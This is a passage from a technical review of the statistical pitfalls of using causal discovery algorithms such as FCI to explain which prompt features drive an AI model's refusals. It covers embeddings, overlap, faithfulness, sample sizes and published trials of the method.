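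To test independence without a conditioning set, one can shuffle one column and see how the statistic behaves when the variables are independent. With a conditioning set Z, one has to shuffle among prompts with the same value of Z, but if Z is continuous, no two prompts share a value. One early kernel test clusters similar values of Z and shuffles within each cluster, which assumes that differences in Z within a cluster don't matter.

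Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover testing dose and refusal given an embedding, although it appears to. Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, treat texts as finite strings of characters. There are only countably many such strings, so an embedding computed from them can't be truly continuous. In practice this makes no difference, because few texts occur twice and the staff still have to assume that similar embeddings behave alike.

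### Embeddings that keep too much or too little

A more basic problem is deciding what an embedding should contain. The refusal label depends only on the text and on randomness in the reply and its judging, so given the complete text, refusal is independent of every prompt feature, including those the assistant reacts to. Conditioning on an embedding that captured the complete text would make FCI delete every edge to refusal, just as conditioning on the drug's name made it delete the edge from opioid status.

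Researchers who estimate effects from text call this a failure of overlap. Overlap requires that, for every value of the conditioning set, the probability that a prompt has the feature is strictly between 0 and 1. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, point out that the text determines a property such as politeness, so the property's probability given the text is always 0 or 1.

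Overlap can fail in practice well before the embedding is perfect. The review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) cites a result by D'Amour and colleagues that strict overlap disappears as the number of conditioning variables grows. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) simulates the problem with a single hidden variable that influences who receives a treatment. Overlap holds given that variable, but the analyst sees only noisy stand-ins for it. As the number of stand-ins grows, more of the estimated treatment probabilities fall below 3 per cent or above 97 per cent. In a test based on prediction errors, a prompt with a 97 per cent chance of mentioning a dose contributes about a ninth as much information as one with a 50 per cent chance.

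Both papers use a smaller representation of the text. Gui and Veitch reduce each text to two numbers, the expected outcome with the feature and without it, and estimate the effect given those numbers. This assumes that the feature can't be predicted with certainty from what remains after removing the parts of the text that only express it. Zhang and Cai select a small set of words and check whether the prediction errors for treatment and outcome are still dependent. A dependence shows that the selection fails at least one of their conditions, but finding none doesn't prove that the selected words are sufficient. Their check also assumes a kind of noise that suits continuous outcomes better than a refusal label.

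An embedding that drops too much creates false dependences. Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, derive their size. If X and Y are independent given the text, their correlation after adjusting for the embedding is:

|λ| × √(R²_X × R²_Y)

R²_X is the share of the remaining variation in X that the full text would explain, R²_Y is the same for Y, and λ is the correlation between the two parts that the embedding misses. If both shares are 10 per cent and λ is 1, the false correlation is 0.1. A test with 5,000 independent prompts would almost certainly reject conditional independence.

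Thams and Lundborg demonstrate the bias with a small language model. For each of 3,000 newsgroup posts, the model wrote a comment and, in a separate call, a summary, so the two were independent given the post. The sentiments of the comment and summary had a correlation of 0.52. Adjusting for either of two standard embeddings of the post only reduced this to 0.22 or 0.23, and the test rejected conditional independence for every embedding they tried. Even adjusting for the average of the model's internal states didn't remove the bias, either because averaging loses information or because the regressions were inaccurate with so few posts.

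The bias is sometimes smaller. Simnacher and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from one embedding of German parliamentary speeches and tested them with other embeddings. In one setting with yes-or-no outcomes, the test wrongly rejected conditional independence in 6 per cent of runs with 1,000 speeches, 48 per cent with 5,000 and 86 per cent with 10,000. When they generated the outcomes from a different embedding, leaving that embedding out of the test caused little harm. They recommend running such a simulation on one's own texts before using the test. The hospital's staff could do this with artificial refusal labels.

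Thams and Lundborg also describe a test that avoids embeddings. When several replies answer the same prompt, the test shuffles one property of the replies within that prompt. The staff could sample several replies to each prompt and test whether refusal and reply length are related given the prompt. The test doesn't work for the dose, which never varies within a prompt.

### Ten features and five prompts per cell

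The theorem doesn't apply to yes-or-no features, because the staff can compare prompts with identical values. But the number of combinations of values doubles with each added feature. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, so 5,000 prompts leave about five per combination even if the features are independent and each appears in half of the prompts. If each appears in only a fifth, about 530 of the combinations have no prompts.

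Suppose the staff test whether an eleventh feature is independent of refusal given these ten, in the even case. The assistant refuses 10 per cent of prompts, so about 61 per cent of cells contain no refusals. A cell is informative only if both the refusal label and the eleventh feature vary within it, which is true of about 35 per cent. The usual chi-squared test still uses one degree of freedom for each of the 1,024 cells, so it rejects independence only if the statistic exceeds about 1,100. Under independence the statistic averages about 450. The test will detect a real dependence only if it more than doubles the statistic, so FCI will delete many true edges.

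Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2023) prove a general version in *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions*. If the number of cells grows faster than the number of observations, the worst-case power of the chi-squared test and the closely related G-test falls to zero. Their own tests use only cells with at least four observations, and set the threshold by shuffling one column within each cell many times and recomputing the statistic. This controls false rejections at any sample size if the rows are independent.

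Better tests can reduce the number of prompts required, but not by much. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) presents the first test for which this number grows more slowly than the number of cells, and proves that no test can improve on its rate for variables with few values. At that rate, each additional yes-or-no feature multiplies the number of prompts by up to about 1.8 instead of 2. Kim and colleagues show that the same rate applies to their shuffling method.

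The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test gains power by adding up the signed differences between observed and expected counts over all cells before squaring, so small differences in the same direction accumulate. It is a good choice if a feature is likely to raise refusals in every cell or lower them in every cell. Like the GCM, it misses effects that average to zero.

### Strong faithfulness

Faithfulness only requires the dependences implied by the graph to differ from zero, so some may be too small to detect with a finite number of prompts. With 5,000 independent prompts, a test at the 5 per cent level has 80 per cent power to detect a correlation of 0.04. The same power requires about 78,000 prompts for a correlation of 0.01 and nearly 8 million for 0.001.

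*Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003) therefore defines a stricter condition for linear models with normal errors. A distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if the partial correlation between two variables exceeds λ in absolute value whenever the graph does not d-separate them. With λ = 0, this is ordinary faithfulness.

The stricter condition changes what a large sample guarantees. A procedure is pointwise consistent if its chance of error goes to zero for each distribution as the sample grows, but the sample size needed may depend on the distribution, which the staff don't know. A procedure is uniformly consistent if one sample size limits the error for all distributions at once. Zhang and Spirtes cite a proof by Robins and colleagues that uniformly consistent causal inference is impossible under the Markov condition and ordinary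 faithfulness if the order of the variables is unknown or common causes may be missing. Knowing that refusal comes last is therefore not enough for the hospital. Strong faithfulness makes the standard algorithms uniformly consistent if no common cause is missing.

Zhang and Spirtes also study a weaker assumption that allows arbitrarily weak arrows but requires correlations to be at least a fixed fraction of the corresponding direct effects. They apply it to the Y structure, in which arrows run from length and profession to dose, and from dose to refusal. If the links into dose can be very weak, a uniformly consistent procedure sometimes has to return "no conclusion". Before concluding that doses cause refusals, the staff should check that length and profession are clearly linked to dose.

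*Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) studies how often strong faithfulness fails. It treats the strengths of a graph's arrows as coordinates, each between −1 and 1. Effects cancel exactly on certain surfaces in this space. Strong faithfulness excludes these surfaces and everything close to them, so the excluded regions have positive volume. Larger and denser graphs have more of these surfaces, and the surfaces are more curved, so strong faithfulness fails in a larger share of the space.

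In simulations, Uhler and colleagues drew arrow strengths uniformly at random for graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each. About 70 per cent of the resulting models violated strong faithfulness for λ = 0.001, about 90 per cent for λ = 0.01 and nearly all for λ = 0.1. The share of violations rose with the number of edges. A table with 5,000 prompts can detect correlations of about 0.04, which is between the last two values of λ.

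Uhler and colleagues also prove lower bounds for particular shapes of graph. For λ = 0.01, their formulas give these minimum shares of violations:

| Shape of the graph | 5 variables | 10 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with one route between any two variables | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| Single ring | 10% | 37% | 85% |
| One variable affects all the middle ones, which all affect the last | 14% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

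The last shape is the most relevant to refusals, because a writer's profession may influence many features that each influence refusal. Effects along these routes can nearly cancel in many ways. Excluding weak arrows reduced violations considerably for trees but barely reduced them for this shape. Counting only the tests that PC relies on made little difference for either.

A single weak dependence among thousands counts as a violation but may affect only one edge, so these shares don't measure how often a learned graph is wrong. The results also assume linear relations, normal errors and uniformly distributed arrow strengths, none of which describes a table of refusals. They do show that near-cancellation, unlike exact cancellation, can occur in a dense graph without any special mechanism.

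### Prompts needed to detect a small effect

The number of prompts required depends on the refusal rates p₁ with the feature and p₀ without it. For a test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, the number per arm (with the feature, and again without it) is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Suppose two opposing effects leave a difference of 2 points, with refusal rates of 51 and 49 per cent. The staff need about 9,800 prompts per arm to detect it, or 19,600 in total. If only a tenth of prompts have the feature, the total rises to about 54,500. A difference of 2 points is easier to detect when refusals are rare; with rates of 6 and 4 per cent, about 1,900 prompts per arm are enough.

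The formula assumes independent prompts. Suppose instead that researchers write 100 templates and fill each with 50 requests, which gives 5,000 prompts. Replies to prompts from the same template tend to be alike, with a correlation ρ of 0.3 between their refusal labels. With m prompts per template, the effective sample size for a feature that the template fixes is:

5,000 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 320

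When the refusal rate is near 50 per cent, the smallest difference a test can detect with 80 per cent power is about 16 points with 320 independent prompts and 4 points with 5,000. More requests per template hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.3, or about 333, without more templates.

A test that ignores the templates and treats the 5,000 prompts as independent will also find dependences that don't exist. It underestimates the standard error by a factor of about four, so at the nominal 5 per cent level it rejects a true independence about 62 per cent of the time. These errors add false edges to the graph. A test that accounts for the templates has little power on this table.

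Features that vary within a template are much easier to study. If half of the requests in every template mention a dose, the staff can compare prompts within templates, which removes the differences between templates. The 5,000 prompts then give about as much information as 7,100 independent ones (5,000/0.7). This assumes that the requests differ from template to template. If the same 50 requests fill every template, there are only 50 requests to compare when studying a feature that the request fixes.

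### How one wrong deletion spreads

A table with 38 variables has 38 × 37 / 2 = 703 pairs. If the variables in every pair were independent, testing each pair once at the 5 per cent level would leave about 35 false edges. Conditioning on one further variable allows another 25,308 tests, and conditioning on two allows 442,890. FCI skips the tests for edges it has already deleted.

The usual concern with running more tests is that they produce more false discoveries. In FCI, they also make it more likely that a true edge is lost, because a single finding of independence permanently deletes an edge. If each of 36 tests has a 99 per cent chance of detecting a true dependence, and their errors are independent, the edge has only a 70 per cent chance of surviving all of them. Errors in overlapping tests tend to coincide, so the chance of survival is higher than this.

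A stricter threshold makes such deletions more common. The Bonferroni correction sets one by dividing the 5 per cent level by the number of tests. With 703 tests, keeping the same power takes about three times as many prompts, or 29,000 per arm for the 2-point difference.

Wrongly deleting an edge can also create a false causal claim elsewhere in the graph. Suppose an assistant ignores doses but reacts to stated professions and to emergencies, which the staff did not record. People in emergencies mention doses more often, and mentioning a dose makes a prompt longer. Stating a profession also makes a prompt longer, but people who state one mention doses less often, which makes their prompts shorter. These effects nearly cancel, so 51 per cent of prompts that state a profession are long, compared with 49 per cent of the rest.

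With perfect tests, FCI deletes only the edge between length (L) and refusal (R), which are independent given dose (D) and profession (P), and correctly writes D ◦→ R. With 5,000 independent prompts, half of which state a profession, the test of L and P misses the 2-point difference about 71 per cent of the time. The error then spreads in three steps:

1. FCI deletes the edge between L and P and records that it needed no other variable to separate them.
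2. D is therefore a collider between L and P, so FCI puts arrowheads at D on both edges.
3. D helped to separate L from R, so it can't be a collider between those two. The edge between D and R must leave D, and FCI writes D → R.

The graph now shows doses as a definite cause of refusals, although this assistant ignores doses. The extra check in Conservative PC doesn't help, because L and P are clearly dependent given D, as they would be if D were a collider.

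### What resampling can repair

Bootstrapping shows how much a graph depends on chance. The staff draw 5,000 rows from their table with replacement, run FCI on the new table, and repeat this many times. In the example above, the edge between length and profession would typically appear in only some of the graphs, and the arrow from dose to refusal would change with it. The staff would then know not to rely on the arrow.

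Ordinary bootstrapping tends to produce graphs with too many edges, because each resampled table keeps the chance associations in the original and adds new ones. For a simple test of two columns at the 5 per cent level, this raises the rate of false rejections to about 17 per cent. Drawing half of the rows without replacement avoids most of this bias, but leaves each run with less power.

Neither method accounts for templates if it draws individual prompts. Almost every template then appears in every new table, so a false edge caused by a few unusual templates looks stable. The staff should instead draw whole templates with all their prompts. If the same requests fill every template, the staff should resample the requests as well.

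The independence tests inside FCI need a similar correction, because resampling whole templates doesn't make the prompts within a template independent. If the template fixes a feature, the staff can shuffle that feature's values among templates instead of among prompts. For the GCM, they can sum the products of errors within each template and calculate the standard deviation from the 100 totals.

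Resampling can't reveal an error that is the same in every resampled table. A missing common cause, a biased label or an exact cancellation will usually produce the same wrong or missing edge each time. An arrow that appears in 95 per cent of the resampled graphs is therefore stable, but its chance of being correct may not be 95 per cent.

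## Trials of FCI where part of the answer is known

To detect an error that recurs in every resampled table, someone must know the correct graph from another source. Researchers usually know it because they simulated the data from a graph of their own. A few have tested FCI on the output of a trained network or on features of texts, which is closer to the hospital's problem.

### A procedure for explaining predictions

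Sani and colleagues adopt the philosopher James Woodward's idea that X helps to explain Y if some intervention on X would change the distribution of Y. They therefore run FCI on a table of interpretable features and the model's predictions, with the background knowledge that a prediction can't cause a feature. The procedure needs nothing from the model except its predictions, so an outsider can apply it to a model whose weights are secret.

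Besides the simpler function of high-level features described earlier, they make these assumptions:

- The features and the prediction together satisfy the Markov condition and faithfulness, and their graph has no cycles.
- No recorded feature fixes the value of another.
- Someone has chosen the features in advance and labelled every input.

The table may also include irrelevant features. The second assumption excludes pairs such as a drug's name and its class. Sani and colleagues warn that automatically extracted features may be deterministically related, so someone may have to select among them first. The first assumption is the doubtful one for prompts, because the text is a common cause of every column.

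### Shapes with a hidden circle

Their simulation avoids that doubt, because a program chooses the features before it draws the image. Each black-and-white image can contain a horizontal bar (H), a vertical bar (V), a circle (C) and a rectangle, plus random pixel noise. An imaginary research subject responds to some images and not to others. For each image, the program draws two numbers u and w uniformly between 0 and 1, and then:

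```
horizontal bar:  probability u
vertical bar:    probability 1 − u
circle:          probability w
rectangle:       probability σ(0.75·H + 0.5·C)
response:        probability σ(−0.5 + 2.5·V + 1.75·C)
```

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and H, V and C are each 1 if the corresponding shape is present and 0 otherwise. Only the vertical bar and the circle affect the response, but the rectangle is also associated with it, partly because circles make both more likely.

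Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images and trained an image network to predict the response from the pixels. The network was right for 81 per cent of 2,000 further images. They then ran FCI on the network's predictions and three of the shapes, leaving out the circle to simulate an unrecorded variable. In the resulting graph, the vertical bar was a possible cause of the prediction, and the rectangle was connected to the prediction by ↔. Both edges are correct, and the second indicates that an unrecorded cause exists.

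In explaining why this works, the paper mistakenly describes the horizontal bar as marginally independent of the response, which means independent when nothing is held fixed. The equations imply that the two are dependent, because both bars depend on u. A vertical bar is present in a third of the images with a horizontal bar and in two thirds of those without one. The probability of a response is 93 per cent with a vertical bar and 58 per cent without, so it is about 69 per cent with a horizontal bar and 81 per cent without. The horizontal bar and the response become independent only when the vertical bar is held fixed. Holding the circle fixed also isn't enough to make the rectangle independent of the response, contrary to what the paper suggests, because a second route connects them through the two bars.

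The slip matters because the reported graph depends on the dependence that the paper denies. If the equations also describe the predictions, perfect tests give:

```
vertical bar ◦→ prediction ↔ rectangle ←◦ horizontal bar ◦–◦ vertical bar
```

FCI separates the horizontal bar from the prediction by holding the vertical bar fixed. The rectangle isn't held fixed, so it must be a collider, which puts an arrowhead at the rectangle and rules it out as a cause of the prediction. The vertical bar is held fixed, so it can't be a collider and remains a possible cause. If the horizontal bar and the prediction had been independent without holding anything fixed, while both stayed associated with the vertical bar, FCI would have made the vertical bar a collider too and wrongly ruled out a true cause.

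The known graph in this trial describes the simulated response, not the network. The network's accuracy of 81 per cent suggests that the two are close, because the response is partly random and even a program that knew the equations would be right only 81.4 per cent of the time. That program would predict a response unless both the vertical bar and the circle were missing. But a network could follow a somewhat different rule and be almost as accurate. If it mispredicted a tenth of the images that had neither shape, perhaps because of their rectangles, its accuracy would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. Drawing the same image with and without a rectangle and comparing the predictions would have shown whether the rectangle affects them, but Sani and colleagues don't report such a test.

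### Birds and chest X-rays

The bird photographs came with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Sani and colleagues merged these into the 26 attributes of their table because some combinations of attributes rarely or never occur. For example, they merged four attributes for a solid, spotted, striped or multi-coloured back into one attribute with five values, including a value for missing information. Merging also removes a near-deterministic relation, since a back with one of these patterns usually doesn't have the others.

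The network classified 87 per cent of the test photographs correctly. FCI used the chi-squared test at the 5 per cent level and held at most four attributes fixed at a time. Across the 50 bootstrap samples, wing shape and wing pattern had the most stable edges into the prediction, followed by tail shape. Since most other attributes had no stable link to the prediction, Sani and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on only a few attributes.

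Low statistical power could produce the same result. Four attributes with five values each form 625 cells, which leaves fewer than six photographs per cell, and the prediction can take nine values. With so little data, the test will often miss a real dependence, and FCI will delete the edge. The limit of four attributes has the opposite effect on some pairs, because FCI keeps a false edge if separating the pair would take five.

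The graph may also describe birds more than the network. The table seems to cover all 3,538 photographs, including the 2,489 that the network trained on, and the predictions usually match the true groups even on new photographs. FCI might therefore return much the same graph if the true groups replaced the predictions. Sani and colleagues do not report testing this. The hospital's staff could test this on their assistant by having a pharmacist mark which prompts deserve a refusal, then running FCI once with those marks and once with the refusal label. An edge that appears only in the second graph would be evidence about the assistant that the prompts alone could not provide.

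Sani and colleagues' X-ray study used 239 images, 120 of which showed pneumonia. Seven yes-or-no features recorded findings in the radiologist's report, such as a nodule or an enlarged heart. The network classified about 75 per cent of the test images correctly. FCI ran on 100 bootstrap samples, and this time it could hold any number of features fixed. Three findings had stable edges into the prediction: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung). The edges were sometimes → and sometimes ◦→.

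Sani and colleagues find this reassuring, since all three conditions are clinically relevant to pneumonia. But the way they chose the images could also explain the edges. The 119 images without pneumonia came from reports with no findings, so all seven features should be 0 for all of them. Any finding therefore identifies a pneumonia patient, and findings that are common among these patients will be associated with whatever else distinguishes the two groups. A network that used some other sign of illness and not effusion would still make predictions associated with effusion. Collections that combine clearly harmful prompts with clearly harmless ones have the same problem, because a feature that occurs only in the harmful prompts will be associated with refusal whether or not it affects the model's response.

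Neither study tested its edges by intervention. Sani and colleagues name validation as a limitation and suggest realistically editing X-rays to add or remove an effusion. They also describe an informal experiment of this kind on a Google image-labelling service. The service gave the label "gun" to a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, and the label changed to "monocular" when someone crudely recoloured the skin.

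The paper compares its graphs with the results of LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods that highlight the parts of an image that contributed to a prediction. These methods could show that the bird's body mattered, but not whether the prediction depended on the wing's shape or its pattern, because both occupy the same pixels. FCI can separate such features if they vary independently enough across photographs. This is also the main reason to use FCI on prompts, where the same words may express both a profession and a clinical tone.

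### Features that a language model proposes

Choosing and labelling features by hand takes time. Liu and colleagues automate both steps with COAT (Causal representation Assistant), the iterative method from the earlier example of apple reviews. COAT is used to study the world that texts describe, not whether a model refuses a prompt, but its trials are useful here because they test FCI on features that a model extracted from text.

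COAT's guarantee has two conditions for the language model that proposes features. In every round, the model must have some chance of proposing a useful new feature. Each useful feature must also remove at least a fixed share c of the information that the text still holds about the outcome. After k useful proposals, what remains is at most:

I(Y; X | W) ≤ (1 − c)ᵏ × I(Y; X)

W is the set of features found so far, and I(Y; X) is the mutual information between the outcome Y and the text X, which measures how much one can learn about the outcome from the text. If c is 0.3, five useful proposals leave at most 17 per cent of that information uncaptured. The other conditions, on FCI and its data, are the Markov condition, faithfulness, valid independence tests, and labels accurate enough to preserve every conditional independence.

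To test COAT, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called AppleGastronome with this graph at its centre:

```
size, aroma, taste → rating → market potential ← nutrition
```

These five factors are the rating's Markov blanket. A sixth factor, juiciness, is a decoy that is related to the rating but not in the blanket. The researchers drew values for all the factors, had GPT-4 write 200 reviews that matched them, and gave COAT only the reviews and ratings. They then counted how many of the five factors each method found. Precision is the share of a method's answers that are right, recall is the share of right answers that it finds, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. With GPT-4 proposing the factors, the averages were:

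| Method | Factors found (of 5) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 2.7 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| One round with sample reviews | 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Sample reviews and step-by-step reasoning | 4.3 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| COAT | 4.0 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step worked almost as well as COAT overall. COAT found slightly fewer of the right factors but was better at leaving out the decoy. Statistical tests are most useful for excluding decoys, because a plausible feature may be unrelated to the outcome once other features are held fixed.

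COAT recovered the edges between factors with F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.97 across ten language models, compared with 0.42 to 0.65 when the same models judged the direction of each pair themselves. With GPT-4o, it found every true edge, but about a fifth of the edges it reported were false. FCI couldn't direct the edge between taste and juiciness, because the independences don't determine its direction.

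These results depend on strong effects. Liu and colleagues derive the number of rows needed to detect a partial correlation ρ while holding m factors fixed. At the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, it is:

n = 31.4 / [ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))]² + m + 3

For a correlation of 0.2 with four factors held fixed, this gives 198 rows, almost exactly the size of the benchmark, so the researchers would often have missed weaker effects. They also tested factors coded as −1, 0 or 1 with partial correlation, which can keep false edges when effects aren't additive.

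A second trial tested edge marks. Liu and colleagues generated 2,000 reviews for each of five small graphs, in which either one variable caused the rating or a latent common cause linked the two. FCI can't determine either mark from these two variables alone, so COAT had to find further features in the reviews that would determine them. Depending on the language model, COAT got 68 to 88 per cent of the marks right, whereas the models got 43 to 60 per cent right by their own reasoning. The models did badly when a graph contradicted common sense. In one graph, market potential caused the rating instead of the reverse, and GPT-4.1 mini got none of the marks right by its own reasoning, while COAT got 60 per cent right with the same model. A language model that supplies background knowledge about refusals could make similar mistakes if an assistant refuses for unexpected reasons.

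### Errors that spread through the procedure

Liu and colleagues also tested whether COAT recovers when it is forced to start with a wrong factor. When they started it with juiciness, COAT kept that factor in the first round and dropped it in the second, after finding better ones. When they started it with colour, which the reviews don't reflect, the tests rejected it immediately. In both cases, COAT had found an average of four of the five right factors after four rounds. In another test, the starting variables were pure noise, and COAT correctly added nothing from the reviews. In a third, an unrecorded common cause influenced both taste and the rating, so COAT gave no estimate of the effect of one on the other.

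All three tests concern unsuitable variables or missing causes, and none introduces labelling errors of increasing size. Labelling errors are the bigger danger for a table of prompts, but the evidence on them is more limited. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model's errors were related to the factors and concluded that they weren't. For GPT-4 the p-value was 0.9997, which supports this. For GPT-3.5 it was 0.03, which at the usual 5 per cent level suggests that the errors did depend on the factors. Both models are several generations old, and current ones probably make fewer errors, but even rare errors can add false edges to the graph when the table is large.

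FCI also lost true edges on data that was only partly simulated. Two of the datasets came from randomized marketing trials, so the true effects are known. Liu and colleagues used versions in which a customer characteristic influenced both the treatment and the outcome, with invented social media posts as the texts. In one trial, emails raised visits to a website by 6.1 percentage points, and COAT found the edge. In the other, text messages raised purchases by 3.3 points, but the learned graph has no edge between message and purchase. It also lacks the edge between purchases and age, the common cause in this dataset. Liu and colleagues attribute the first missing edge to a violation of faithfulness and the second to a weak correlation. A test with too little power could explain both.

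In a medical dataset, several known causal relations didn't show up as dependences even when FCI ran on the original table. Liu and colleagues therefore compared COAT's graph with the graph FCI learned from that table, rather than with the true graph. This comparison can show whether COAT extracts the right features from the text, but it can't reveal FCI's mistakes.

### Algorithms under violated assumptions

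Simulation benchmarks cover far more cases, but their data usually include no text. In *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching*, Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) ran 11 algorithms on more than 60,000 simulated datasets. They began with data that met most of the algorithms' assumptions, then violated one assumption at a time by adding latent common causes, measurement errors, cancelling effects or rows that depended on earlier rows. The graphs had 5 to 50 variables, and each dataset had 100 or 1,000 rows.

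Most algorithms performed significantly worse when an assumption failed. But PC and Greedy Equivalence Search did badly on large, dense graphs in every scenario. With 20 variables and 1,000 rows, their F1 scores were consistently worse than those of a random graph, even though the researchers had used the true graphs to choose the best settings for each dataset. On graphs with five variables, both algorithms did better than chance. They did less badly on a second measure that also gives credit for correctly leaving edges out, which indicates that their main fault was missing true edges. Montagna and colleagues attribute the decline to dependences too weak to detect, which become more common as graphs grow denser.

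FCI appears only in an appendix, in tests with latent common causes, because no simple way was found to compare its partial ancestral graphs with the output of the other algorithms. But FCI begins by deleting edges exactly as PC does, so it should miss many of the same edges.

Surprisingly, several algorithms ordered the variables more accurately in the scenario with cancelling effects than without them. Montagna and colleagues explain that cancellation makes the data look as if they came from a sparser graph with the same causal order, and sparser graphs are easier to learn. A good score for ordering therefore doesn't mean that an algorithm found the cancelled edge. The algorithms that coped best with violations, which use the slope of the data's log density, are also strongest at ordering. Their ordering ability is less useful for refusals, because the staff already know that the refusal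 comes last. The theory behind these algorithms is also for continuous variables.

Later work has extended the approach to gradient-based methods like NOTEARS. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) reports that none of the methods it covers allows for latent common causes or measurement errors. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that algorithms designed for violated assumptions typically address only one or two of them. FCI, for example, allows for latent common causes and selection but not for labelling errors or exact relations, and a table of prompts can have all four.

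Algorithms also fail when every assumption holds. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, simulated 90 datasets from graphs with five variables and about five edges. They scored every possible graph with neural networks of the same kind that had generated the data, so neither the search nor the choice of model could have caused the failures. They recovered only 34 of the 90 graphs with 2,500 rows and 35 with 8,000, even counting a graph as correct if it implied the same independences as the true one. The datasets that needed 8,000 rows all had an estimated strong-faithfulness threshold below 0.05, meaning some of their dependences were very weak.

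### How a benchmark's design affects the result

A high score may also reflect the researchers' choice of graphs. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, show this with two algorithms, FLOP and DirectLiNGAM, on simulated data without latent common causes. FLOP can determine only the directions that the independences imply, so the researchers chose the other directions at random. DirectLiNGAM can find every direction if effects are linear and the noise isn't normally distributed, which was true in this test.

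FLOP nevertheless did better than DirectLiNGAM on random graphs with 50 variables. In most of these graphs, the independences determine nearly all the directions, so guessing the rest caused few errors. Kugler and colleagues then simulated chains of 50 variables, in which the independences determine none of the directions. FLOP still found the right edges, but it guessed their directions and did worse than DirectLiNGAM.

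The hospital's table is probably like the chain in this respect, because most of its features are associated with one another and FCI needs unconnected pairs to find colliders. A score from random graphs would therefore overstate how many arrows FCI can direct in a table of prompts.

Another shortcut, harder to notice, is to sort the columns by variance. This can recover much of the causal order in many simulations, because variables further along the order have larger variances. Rescaling the columns removes this clue, but Kugler and colleagues show that one way of building the rescaling into the simulation also brings the effects closer to cancelling out. They conjecture that every benchmark has such side effects, and recommend weakening each assumption gradually to find where an algorithm fails.

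Causal discovery algorithms can also be tested without simulation, on physical devices whose causal graph is known. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) tests a cautious variant of PC on 10,000 measurements of 11 variables from one such device, a laboratory light tunnel. The variant performed about as well as standard algorithms on these data. In the paper's simulations, it made essentially no false discoveries, whereas PC, Conservative PC and Greedy Equivalence Search all made errors. Each variable in such a device is a separate physical quantity, whereas prompt features overlap in the same words.

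### Artificial refusals on real prompts

An algorithm's failures in simulation are more likely than its successes to carry over to data on refusals. If it misses edges when the rows are independent, the variables are measured without error and the graph is small, it is unlikely to do better on a table of prompts. Success is weaker evidence because simulated variables are generated from a causal graph and so automatically satisfy the Markov condition, whereas features read off a finished text may not satisfy it.

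The hospital's staff can make the trial more like their own case by keeping the real prompts and replacing only the refusals. They could mark each prompt as refused with a probability of 20 per cent if it mentions a dose and 5 per cent otherwise, then run FCI. They would repeat this with 200 new sets of labels and count how often FCI keeps the edge from dose to refusal and how often it adds a false edge from length. The table keeps the real associations between features and the real number of prompts per template. If the artificial refusals are based on hand-checked doses, it also keeps the real labelling errors. Frequent failures would show that this table can't support the analysis even if the assistant followed a simple rule.

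They can also use the hospital's own data to test how often FCI mistakes a latent common cause for a definite effect. To do this, they can mark emergencies by hand, let emergencies instead of doses raise the artificial refusal rate, and leave the emergency column out of the data given to FCI. An arrow → from dose to refusal is then an error, while ◦→ and ↔ are acceptable.

Neither version tests whether the assistant reacts to only a few properties of the text, because the staff have built that assumption into the rule. To see how much the assumption matters, they can weaken it in steps, as Kugler and colleagues advise. For example, they can let a growing share of the artificial refusals depend on a text embedding that isn't in the table, and note when false edges begin to appear.

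## Causal graphs learned from the prompts and replies of language models

The staff chose the rule that artificial refusals follow, so they know what the graph should look like. Nobody knows the correct graph for a real assistant's refusals, so researchers who learn a graph from a real model's replies need another way to check it. The checks they have used so far are weaker than they look. At least three studies since 2023 have learned graphs of this kind. None used FCI, and only the most recent used an algorithm that allows for latent common causes.

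### Rephrased programming problems

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-Based Code Generation*, asked how the wording of a programming problem affects the code that a model writes. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rephrase problems from a public collection, then gave the results to GPT-Neo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. For each of these models they had 6,000 rows and 277 columns:

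- 12 yes-or-no columns for the rephrasing instructions, for example to make the problem shorter or more formal
- 255 linguistic features of the text, such as the number of nouns
- 10 measures of the code, such as the share of test cases it passes

Ji and colleagues used DiBS, which is gradient-based like NOTEARS. It looks for acyclic graphs over the recorded columns and can't represent a latent common cause. They ran it once on the instructions and linguistic features and once on the linguistic features and code measures, then joined the two graphs. The joined graph therefore can't contain a direct arrow from an instruction to the code. Omitting that arrow is right only if the recorded features carry the whole effect of the wording, as Ji and colleagues assume their 255 features do.

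Most of those features were not in the final graphs. Ji and colleagues removed uncorrelated features before running DiBS, reasoning that a missing correlation typically indicates d-separation. This step relies on faithfulness, because it also removes features whose effects cancel. After they also removed unconnected nodes, the graphs had 45 to 50 nodes and 177 to 192 edges, or seven to nine neighbours per node on average. Even with only two neighbours per node, most of the graphs that Uhler and colleagues simulated had near-cancellations, and these become more common as graphs get denser.

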